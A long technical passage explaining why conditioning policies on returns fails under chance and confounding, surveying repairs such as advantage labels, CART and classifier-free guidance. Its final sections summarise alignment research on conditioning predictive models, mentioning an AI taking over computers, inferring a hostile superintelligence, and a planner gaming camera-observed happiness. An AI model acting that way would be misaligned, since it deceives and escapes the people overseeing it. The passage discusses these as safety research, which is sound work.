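Conditioning on a positive advantage should improve on the data because of the performance difference lemma, a result from 2002. By this lemma, a new policy's expected return equals the old policy's plus the expected sum of the old policy's advantages for the actions the new policy takes. If each of those advantages is positive, the new policy is better. For example, the robot that always takes the market route earns 9.8 + 1.6 = 11.4.

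Gao and colleagues change the advantage estimate to suit the task. When outcomes depend on chance, they use Q − V, because Q already averages over everything that can follow the action. When rewards arrive late, they use the actual return minus V, which is affected by luck again but doesn't require the networks to pass the reward backwards step by step. They also keep V at the behaviour policy's values in the stochastic tests, because they train V directly on the next states in the log, and pushing it towards the best recorded outcomes would favour lucky ones too.

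On the nine walking and running logs, the Advantage-Conditioned Transformer averaged 79.6, implicit Q-learning 76.9, conservative Q-learning 73.8 and the Decision Transformer 72.2. Unlike ESPER, the Advantage-Conditioned Transformer learned to win every time in 2048. It also beat the Decision Transformer on walking robots with noisy actions. Imitating the top 10% of trajectories worked well there at first, but performance collapsed as the network fitted the lucky episodes more closely. When all reward was moved to the end of the episode, the Decision Transformer scored highest, averaging 88.0, followed by the Advantage-Conditioned Transformer at 81.7, implicit Q-learning at 62.7 and conservative Q-learning at 13.4.

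Advantage labels also work when the log contains only fragments of episodes. Calculating a one-step advantage requires only a state, an action, a reward and the next state from the log, whereas a return-to-go requires the rest of the episode. The Decision Transformer's performance dropped sharply when Gao and colleagues cut trajectories into short chunks.

### Opponents

A weak opponent distorts a log the way good luck does. If a player won with a reckless move because the opponent missed the reply, return conditioning will favor that move even against a stronger opponent. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*, Tang, Cheng and Kumar (2025) introduce CART, which relabels the log with the return each action would earn against the best possible reply.

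One of their test games shows why chance needs separate treatment. The player chooses among three actions. Two of them always pay 8. After the third, the opponent picks one of two replies:

| Opponent's reply | What can follow | Player's best average |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90%: a choice of payoffs 5, 5 or 0; 10%: a choice of 15, 1 or 2 | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6 |
| Second | a choice of 15, 1 or 2 | 15 |

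A sensible opponent gives the first reply, so the third action is worth 6 and the player should take one of the others. A Decision Transformer conditioned on a return of 15 takes the third action, because no other action ever returned that much. An earlier repair, the Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer, accounts for the opponent's worst reply but not for the probabilities of the outcomes that follow. Since 15 is possible after either reply, it can overrate the third action too.

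CART trains three value functions together. The first averages over chance outcomes for each pair of player action and opponent reply, the second takes the minimum over the opponent's replies, and the third takes the maximum over the player's next actions. Expectile regression approximates the minimum and the maximum. An ordinary Decision Transformer then trains on the resulting values in place of the returns-to-go.

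CART had the best worst-case return on average over five small games against an opponent that always replies optimally, with the least variation. The logs held 100,000 games of random play and covered every possible course of events. Tang and colleagues leave larger games, such as simplified poker, to future work, so it is unclear how well the method works when the logs are incomplete.

### Advantage labels on real robots

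Advantage conditioning has since moved from simulation to physical robots that fold laundry. In *π∗0.6*, a robotics company's account of its own system, Physical Intelligence (2025) applies it to a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and written instructions and outputs robot movements. The company first trains a general model on existing data, with advantages among the inputs. For each new task, robots then attempt the work while people step in to correct them. Engineers use this experience to update the advantage estimates and train the model again, then condition it on a favourable advantage when it acts.

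The company reports that its robots folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso on a professional machine. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. The gain includes the effect of the human corrections, so it doesn't measure advantage conditioning by itself.

According to *ALIGN* (2026), the model receives only a positive or negative label, derived from differences between learned scores. Another robot policy, χ₀, also reduces its estimated advantage to a yes-or-no label. Conditioning on such a label is a form of success conditioning in which success means "better than expected". The operator always asks for "positive", so no one has to guess an achievable number. The label loses information, since an action barely better than usual gets the same label as one that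 is far better.

The robot systems also use the outer loop from 2019, which the 2021 transformers had dropped. *Physical AI* (2026), a review, describes advantage conditioning as a way to alternate batches of robot experience with offline updates. Engineers can then test each new version of the network on the robot before using it to collect the next batch, instead of updating the network after every action.

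### Turning up the effect of a label

Success conditioning often changes the policy only slightly. In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) change it more by using classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. The technique trains a diffusion model to generate with and without a condition, such as a caption, then amplifies the difference between the two predictions so that the picture matches its caption more closely.

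Applied to actions, guidance with weight w aims at the policy

π_w(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) × P(success | s, a)^w

where π₀ is the behaviour policy. With w = 0 this is plain imitation and with w = 1 it is success conditioning. For the robot with the nine-minute limit, w = 3 raises the share of market trips to 80% and the success rate to 90%, compared with 50% and 75% for success conditioning. For a single decision, a weight of 3 has the effect of three rounds of success conditioning without any new trips. In longer tasks it achieves less than three rounds, because the success rates still assume that all later choices follow the old policy.

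Frans and colleagues call their method CFGRL. On offline reinforcement learning tasks, they found that performance rose reliably with the guidance weight. They stress that the method can work without a value function, for example by strengthening a policy that imitates trajectories labelled with the goals they reached. The only extra requirement is training the model to predict actions without the condition as well.

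However, guidance amplifies whatever the label selects, so it does not remove luck. When the operator asks for a return of exactly 15, the robot already picks the bridge 91% of the time, and w = 3 would raise that to 99.6%. Guidance therefore needs a sound label, such as true success or an estimated advantage.

*CFG-Policy* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to combine two policies, one that explores and one that exploits what works. It trains one of them through interaction, whereas CFGRL learns from a fixed log.

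### Does the old machinery come back?

Nearly all the repairs need a value function or a model of the environment, and upside-down reinforcement learning and the Decision Transformer were meant to control agents without either.

| Method | What the policy receives | What else the engineer must train |
|---|---|---|
| ESPER | average return of a cluster | clustering network, action predictor, dynamics model, return predictor |
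| Dichotomy of Control | code for future behaviour | encoder, network that detects luck in the code, generator of codes, value function |
| SPLT | code chosen by search | world model, encoders for both kinds of code |
| Advantage-Conditioned Transformer | estimated advantage | two value functions, predictor of the highest advantage |
| CART | value against the best reply | three value functions |
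| Physical Intelligence's robot model | positive or negative label | model that scores the robot's situation |
| CFGRL | success or goal, with a weight | prediction without the condition |

Some addition of this kind is hard to avoid, because a single trajectory records only one of the outcomes that chance could have produced. To learn about the others, a method has to compare trajectories in which the agent behaved similarly but the environment responded differently. Averaging their returns amounts to estimating a value.

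But in 2021 Chen and colleagues worried about bootstrapping and about policies that exploit errors in a learned function, not about values themselves. ESPER and Dichotomy of Control do not bootstrap. They fit their averages to recorded returns, which is ordinary supervised learning. They require an awkward training game between networks, however, and they still cannot stitch. ESPER also uses its dynamics model more safely than a planner would, because it uses the model only to detect luck. *Physical AI* warns that a policy may exploit the errors of a world model to inflate its estimated return, which could happen to SPLT.

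The charge is largely fair for the Advantage-Conditioned Transformer and CART. Both do the backward calculation that return conditioning was meant to replace, then use the transformer only to turn the resulting values into actions. The transformer does this cautiously, by imitating recorded actions while the value functions stay frozen. Implicit Q-learning already works in much the same way, extracting its policy by giving more weight to recorded actions with a high advantage.

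The case for adding a transformer to the values is then based on the scores. The combination beats implicit Q-learning by 2.7 points on the ordinary walking logs and by 19 points when the reward comes at the end, although the plain Decision Transformer scores even higher with the delayed reward. The 19-point lead depended on using actual returns in the labels, which would let luck affect them again if the environment were random. In 2048, which has random tiles and a single reward at the end, the estimate that excludes luck still worked well. Gao and colleagues did not test a walking robot with both noisy actions and a delayed reward, where an engineer would have to choose between the two estimates.

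## What does the failure show about prediction and control?

Nearly all the repairs involve training extra networks to estimate averages. In the gambling game, a perfectly trained return-conditioned network already contains those averages, spread across its outputs for different requested returns. An engineer can extract the best action from the network, but not by requesting a high return.

### Two questions about one log

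An operator who requests a return of 5 wants the action with the best expected payoff. The network instead predicts the action that usually comes next, assuming that the desired outcome will happen. *You Can't Count on Luck* words this as "in my experience what action do I typically take next". Everyone who has won a lottery jackpot bought a ticket, so a network conditioned on winning the jackpot would correctly predict buying a ticket, even though buying one is a bad investment.

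The operator needs to know P(R | a), the probability of each return R after action a. The network instead predicts P(a | R), the probability of action a given return R. If the environment is deterministic and the operator requests the best achievable return, both favor the same actions, because an action that led to that return once can lead to it again. When outcomes depend on chance, the two can favor different actions.

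### Reading the values out of the network

Bayes' rule converts the backward answer into the forward one:

P(R | a) = P(a | R) × P(R) / P(a)

The table lists a perfect network's output for each request in the gambling game and how often each payoff occurs in the log of 600 games.

| Payoff | Share of games | Large bet | Small bet | Safe choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 1/6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −6 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
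| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying each probability of the small bet by the share of games in its row gives the share of all games in which the player made that bet and got that payoff. This is 1/6 for the payoff of −6 and 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6, for the payoff of 1. The small bet therefore paid −6 half the time and 1 the other half, so its true average is −2.5. The same arithmetic gives −5 for the large bet and 1 for the safe choice. An agent that picks the action with the highest average makes the safe choice every time, which none of the four requests achieved.

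It also works on the log of 10,000 decisions for which no request led to the best policy. With a request for 1, the model trained on that log chooses the good action half the time. In the log, 1.98% of decisions earned 1 and the good action was taken in 1%, so the good action succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.0198 / 0.01 = 0.99.

In longer tasks, the frequencies of returns vary by state, so the engineer needs a second network to predict them. This network can be trained without bootstrapping.

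The method is fragile, however, because it depends on the network's outputs for returns that no operator would request. If the network wrongly gives the safe choice a probability of 10% when conditioned on a return of −15, the recovered average for that choice falls from 1 to about 0.24. Dividing by a small P(a) magnifies errors for rare actions, and the formula is undefined for actions missing from the log.

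*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) reports another problem, which is that return-conditioned policies often do not reliably change their behaviour when the requested return changes. If a network gave the same action probabilities for every requested return, Bayes' rule would assign the same value to every action. The paper's method, Q-ALIGN DT, uses a value network during training so that the predicted value of the policy's actions changes consistently with the requested return.

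### One step of improvement

The recovered values are the average returns the recorded agents went on to earn. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value does at least as well as the recorded agents did on average, but it can fall far short of the best policy.

In the two-street example, over a shift of 20 steps, the drivers made so many more mistakes on the good street that they averaged about 0.11 points there and 0.5 on the poor street. A robot that chooses the action with the higher average therefore takes the poor street. Once there, it picks the right action at every step, because that action also has the higher average, and it earns 10 points, compared with the drivers' overall average of 0.3. The same robot would have earned 20 on the good street.

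To find this out, the engineer has to calculate what the good street is worth to a robot that no longer makes the drivers' mistakes. Because the robot's improved policy avoids the good street, new trips would not help unless the robot deliberately tried it. The engineer can do the calculation from the old log with dynamic programming.

### What the training loss measures

A network that played the gambling game better than the perfect predictor would make the safe choice nearly every time the operator requested 1. Its training loss would be higher than the predictor's, because a third of the training games that paid 1 were small bets.

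If the network assigns probability p to the small bet, its average loss on those games is −(1/3) × ln p − (2/3) × ln(1 − p). The loss is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Probability of the small bet | Loss in nats | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (the perfect predictor) | 0.64 | −0.17 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 1.02 | −1.63 |
| 0 | infinite | 1 |

The second and third networks have almost the same loss, although the careful one gains 0.83 points per game and the reckless one loses 1.63. Further training would move both to one third, which would make the reckless network better and the careful one worse while reducing the loss by about the same amount in each case. The network receives the payoffs only as labels, so they never enter the calculation as amounts to gain or lose.

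### Does training on prediction produce planners?

The best policy in the gambling game only requires comparing three averages, yet a network can reach the lowest possible loss without ever acting on that comparison. This counts against a strong version of the common argument that a network trained on prediction will learn to plan because it cannot predict purposeful behaviour well without learning what the behaviour is for. Training does encourage the network to learn what follows from each action, because P(a | R) depends on P(R | a), but not to prefer the action with the best consequences.

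The argument is stronger in a deterministic environment, such as the 20-node graph used for the random walks. To predict the first move of a walk that reached the goal in exactly four steps, the network has to identify which neighbouring nodes can reach the goal in three. This is close to search, though a network could also memorise the answers for such a small graph.

It is even stronger when the recorded agents planned. Suppose a log holds the trips of a taxi driver who compares every route given the day's traffic and takes the quickest. A network that compares routes in the same way will predict the driver's turns better than one that has memorised common turns, so minimising the loss favours something like planning. The network would also learn the faults in the driver's planning. If the driver always forgets about the bridge, a network that also leaves it out will have the lowest loss.

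Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, make a similar distinction for language models. They imagine a pure predictor, which makes each output the best prediction available and does not choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. They argue that such a model would never take over the world's computers to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would. Teacher forcing is consistent with this description, because the model's output has no effect on the next input during training. Hubinger and colleagues treat it as a separate question whether a trained network behaves as a pure predictor outside its training data.

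### Control as inference

Researchers had tried to derive good actions from conditional probabilities well before the Decision Transformer, and they met the same problem with luck. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reviews this work. The method adds to each step of an episode a yes-or-no variable for whether the step was "optimal", and sets the probability of a yes to exp(reward). Conditioning on a yes at every step then gives a distribution over trajectories:

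P(trajectory | all steps optimal) ∝ P(trajectory under the environment's dynamics) × exp(total reward)

If the environment is deterministic, every feasible trajectory has the same first factor, so the one with the highest reward is the most probable. Inference then gives the same result as planning.

The gambling game shows how chance affects this approach. Subtracting 5 from every payoff keeps the probabilities from exceeding 1 and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. A winning large bet then counts as optimal with probability exp(0) = 1, and a safe choice with probability exp(−4), or about 0.018. Among the 600 games, about 100 winning large bets count as optimal, along with four safe choices and two small bets. Conditioning on optimality therefore makes the agent place the large bet about 95% of the time.

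This is success conditioning with a poor label. Russo's faithful label moved the gambler towards the safe choice, but the exponential inflates the best outcomes so much that an action's success rate no longer reflects its average payoff.

Levine's diagnosis is that conditioning on success changes the predicted behaviour of the environment as well as the agent's. A large bet really wins half the time. Among the games marked optimal, it wins practically every time. The resulting policy would suit an agent that could also influence the coin. In the backward calculation, the difference comes down to one term. Here r is the reward, s′ the next state, and V the value of a state, computed as a smoothed maximum over the actions available there:

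- conditioning on success: Q(s, a) = r + log E[exp(V(s′))]
- holding the dynamics fixed: Q(s, a) = r + E[V(s′)]

In the first line, one excellent next state can outweigh many terrible ones. Levine derives the second line by holding the environment's probabilities fixed, so that only the policy can change. The second line is the usual dynamic programming step, except that the smoothed maximum also gives the agent some credit for varying its actions.

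| Action | Conditioning on success | Dynamics held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Large bet | 94.8% | 0.2% |
| Small bet | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| Safe choice | 3.5% | 96.8% |
| Average payoff | −4.75 | 0.88 |

As the rewards grow, the policy in the last column gets closer to always making the safe choice. ESPER and Dichotomy of Control look for labels that leave the odds of chance events unchanged. Levine's correction imposes the same condition directly, but it needs the expected value of the next state, which a network that predicts only actions does not provide.

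### Planning as a kind of inference of its own

*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) compares planning with the standard inference problems for a probabilistic model. One is to find the single most probable trajectory, weighted by reward. This selects the agent's actions and the chance events together, much as beam search over whole trajectories does. Another is to find the sequence of actions that does best when averaged over chance events. This accounts for chance but fixes the actions in advance.

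Suppose the robot can drive to a fork where a sign shows whether the bridge is up, which it is on half of all days. Crossing earns 15 points if the bridge is down and 3 if it is up, and a detour from the fork earns 8 either way. The market route earns 10. The best fixed sequence of actions through the fork is to cross every day, which averages 9, so a program that compares fixed sequences sends the robot to the market. A robot that reads the sign and crosses only when the bridge is down earns 15 on half the days and 8 on the others, an average of 11.5. Planning therefore has to choose a rule for responding to events, which neither standard question covers.

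Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues write all these questions as one optimisation problem in which only the weights on certain uncertainty terms differ, and planning has its own weights. In a deterministic environment, planning and the two standard questions above have the same best value. When outcomes are random, only the planning weights are exact, and for an ordinary problem with a manageable number of states the solution reproduces value iteration. Their formula scores returns exponentially, so maximising it also favours risk at most settings. The score approaches the plain expected return as the exponent shrinks to zero.

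They tested the idea on 5,000 small random problems. When outcomes depended heavily on chance, their approximate planning method beat even exact answers to the standard questions. When chance mattered little, the exact answers won. On six domains from a 2011 planning competition, their method clearly beat the most sophisticated rival in the two domains with appreciable randomness and was competitive in the other four. They also built a problem in which the agent could give up some reward to make reacting to events less necessary. Their method kept reacting and earned 1, while the rival, which assumes a fixed sequence of actions, gave up the reward and earned 0.33.

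### When the recorded agent knew more than the log

In the gambling game, Bayes' rule recovers the right averages because the player chose at random. Now suppose a dispatcher checks the boat timetable every morning and sends the robot over the bridge if no boat is due, which is half of the days, and to the market otherwise. The log doesn't include the timetable. Every bridge trip in the log earned 15 and every market trip earned 11.

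When asked for a return of 15, the robot takes the bridge. It would do the same under Bayes' rule, which gives the bridge a value of 15, and under Q-learning or any of the repairs that average over similar trips. Without the timetable, it crosses every day and averages 9, but it would have earned 11 by always going to the market. Confounding differs from luck in what the log contains. When luck is the problem, the log contains the losing bets and return conditioning ignores them. Here the log has no bad bridge trips, because the dispatcher prevented them.

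*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices and their results learns, correctly, that an opened box contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, but it still predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize.

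The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written do(a), which gives no information about what was already in the boxes. If θ is the position of the prize and o the result, then

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | θ, a) × P(θ), summed over both positions

This correctly gives the prize a probability of 1/2. But the formula needs a model that includes θ, and a log that records only the opened box and its contents does not supply one.

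Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion and distinguish it from the ordinary statistical problem of confounded records. It occurs when the agent uses its own action as evidence, and it can happen even with a complete model. They show this with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25, and the expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10%. An agent that imitates this expert without knowing the best arm might pull arm 3. If it treats the pull as the expert's, it multiplies the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any other arm, by six. If the arm then fails to pay, it divides those odds by only three, so they are still twice what they were before the pull.

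In one sample run, the agent pulled arm 3 on 19 of 20 rounds and collected five rewards, although arm 1 was best. In three runs where the agent treated its pulls as interventions, it tried several arms and ended up mostly pulling arm 1.

The Decision Transformer may likewise use past actions to infer which of the recorded policies it is continuing. This inference is sound when the actions come from the log, but it can be wrong if the network's own random choice looks like the choice of a well-informed player.

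The argument also applies to requests. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is itself an action, so conditioning on the goal gives false information about hidden facts. In the gambling game, the hidden fact can be how the coin will land. Requesting 5 then affects the prediction in the same way as learning that the coin will land in the gambler's favor.

Training can remove the delusion if an expert is available. The agent acts, the expert shows what they would have done in the same situation, and the loss compares the agent's prediction with the expert's choice. This isn't possible with only a log, a case Ortega and colleagues left as an open problem. They expect the delusion to be negligible when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. For example, if the robot's camera could see approaching boats from the depot, the dispatcher's timetable would hardly matter.

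### Can sequence modelling replace reinforcement learning?

Chen and colleagues hoped that a sequence model could replace value functions and policy gradients, and that it would benefit from scale as language models had. Their scores on nearly deterministic tasks gave them some reason to hope so.

A few months later, Ortega and colleagues answered the general question "no", at least without further assumptions. *You Can't Count on Luck* argues that a better label is enough, without explicit causal reasoning. A better label is enough for luck, but it does not help with the dispatcher's log.

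Levine and Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues suggest a more favourable reading of the original ambition, in which control can be a problem of probabilistic inference if the inference problem is the right one. A model that predicts returns and next states as well as actions could supply everything the calculation needs, as the Trajectory Transformer partly does. But an agent still has to average over chance outcomes and compare the actions, which the return-conditioned methods left out. In a long task, the comparison has to run backwards through every state, which amounts to dynamic programming, though defenders of sequence modelling could reasonably call it a small addition.

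### Asking a predictor for good outcomes

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have argued about whether conditioning a predictor on good outcomes is a safer way to get useful work from AI than training it to maximise a reward.

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a post on the Alignment Forum, starts from a Decision Transformer trained on human games of Breakout. When asked for a high score, it should play like a human who gets one. The post generalises this to any generative model trained on people's attempts at a task. This is appealing for safety because such an agent stays close to what people do, whereas an agent that maximises a reward may find a strategy nobody anticipated. *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks* provides code for trying this on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-J, with the desired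 reward in the prompt.

Someone still has to choose the target reward. A comment on *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* proposes using a fixed percentile of the rewards seen so far, such as the 95th, and raising the target as the agent improves. This avoids targets far outside the data, but the agent can still favor actions that earned high rewards by luck. In the gambling game, the 95th percentile is 5, so the agent would place the large bet every time.

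Hubinger and colleagues give the most detailed case for conditioning. They propose using a powerful language model to predict what human researchers would write, for instance about alignment, and they consider this the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work from such models. Much of their paper concerns what can go wrong. The central difficulty is that requesting a good outcome also changes what the model infers about the world in which that outcome occurred. Similarly, if we learn that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we conclude that it is already buried there today.

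A model may infer a strange cause for the condition it is given, and a model with more information may infer a stranger one. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of conditioning a model on a certain man having moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him may infer that he went home to his family, but if its data show that he grew up there, it may infer that there was an earthquake. They worry that asking a model for something as unlikely as a full solution to the alignment problem, written today, could lead it to infer that a hostile superintelligence had tricked everyone into accepting a false one.

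They also tried a simple version on a GPT-3.5 model. Given the title of a paper that promised a full solution, the model wrote that no single solution exists. When they added the name of a respected research group to the title, it wrote a paper that claimed to present a full solution. The prompt had selected for text that made this claim, and they could not tell whether the text was the model's best attempt at a solution.

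This resembles the gambling game, except that mistaken solutions succeed through persuasion rather than luck. Suppose that for every correct solution a model could imagine people writing, there are ten mistaken ones that would also win experts' endorsement. A perfect predictor asked for an endorsed solution would then produce a mistaken one ten times in eleven. The bound of Brandfonbrener and colleagues has the same structure, since it depends on how common flukes are relative to the requested outcome.

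Hubinger and colleagues suggest several countermeasures. An operator can condition on more evidence, such as technical reviews and signed endorsements, to rule out jokes and fiction, but this helps only if the mistaken solutions would fail the extra checks. Engineers can also label the training text with its source and date, or remove the information that makes the request look implausible.

An alternative is to have the model predict the consequences of each action and choose the action with the best ones. This corrects for luck, but Hubinger and colleagues consider it dangerous when the model predicts only what people can observe. A planner that chooses actions by whether people will appear happy on camera may choose one that makes them look happy without being happy. Conditioning searches less hard for such actions, but it will still reproduce them if they are common among the recorded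 successes.

Conditioning may also require a larger model than direct training does for the same task, and the larger model may be more dangerous. Requests that a model rates as plausible are the least likely to make it infer something strange, but Hubinger and colleagues note that if requests are kept plausible, a model limited to the present can do only what someone alive today might plausibly do.
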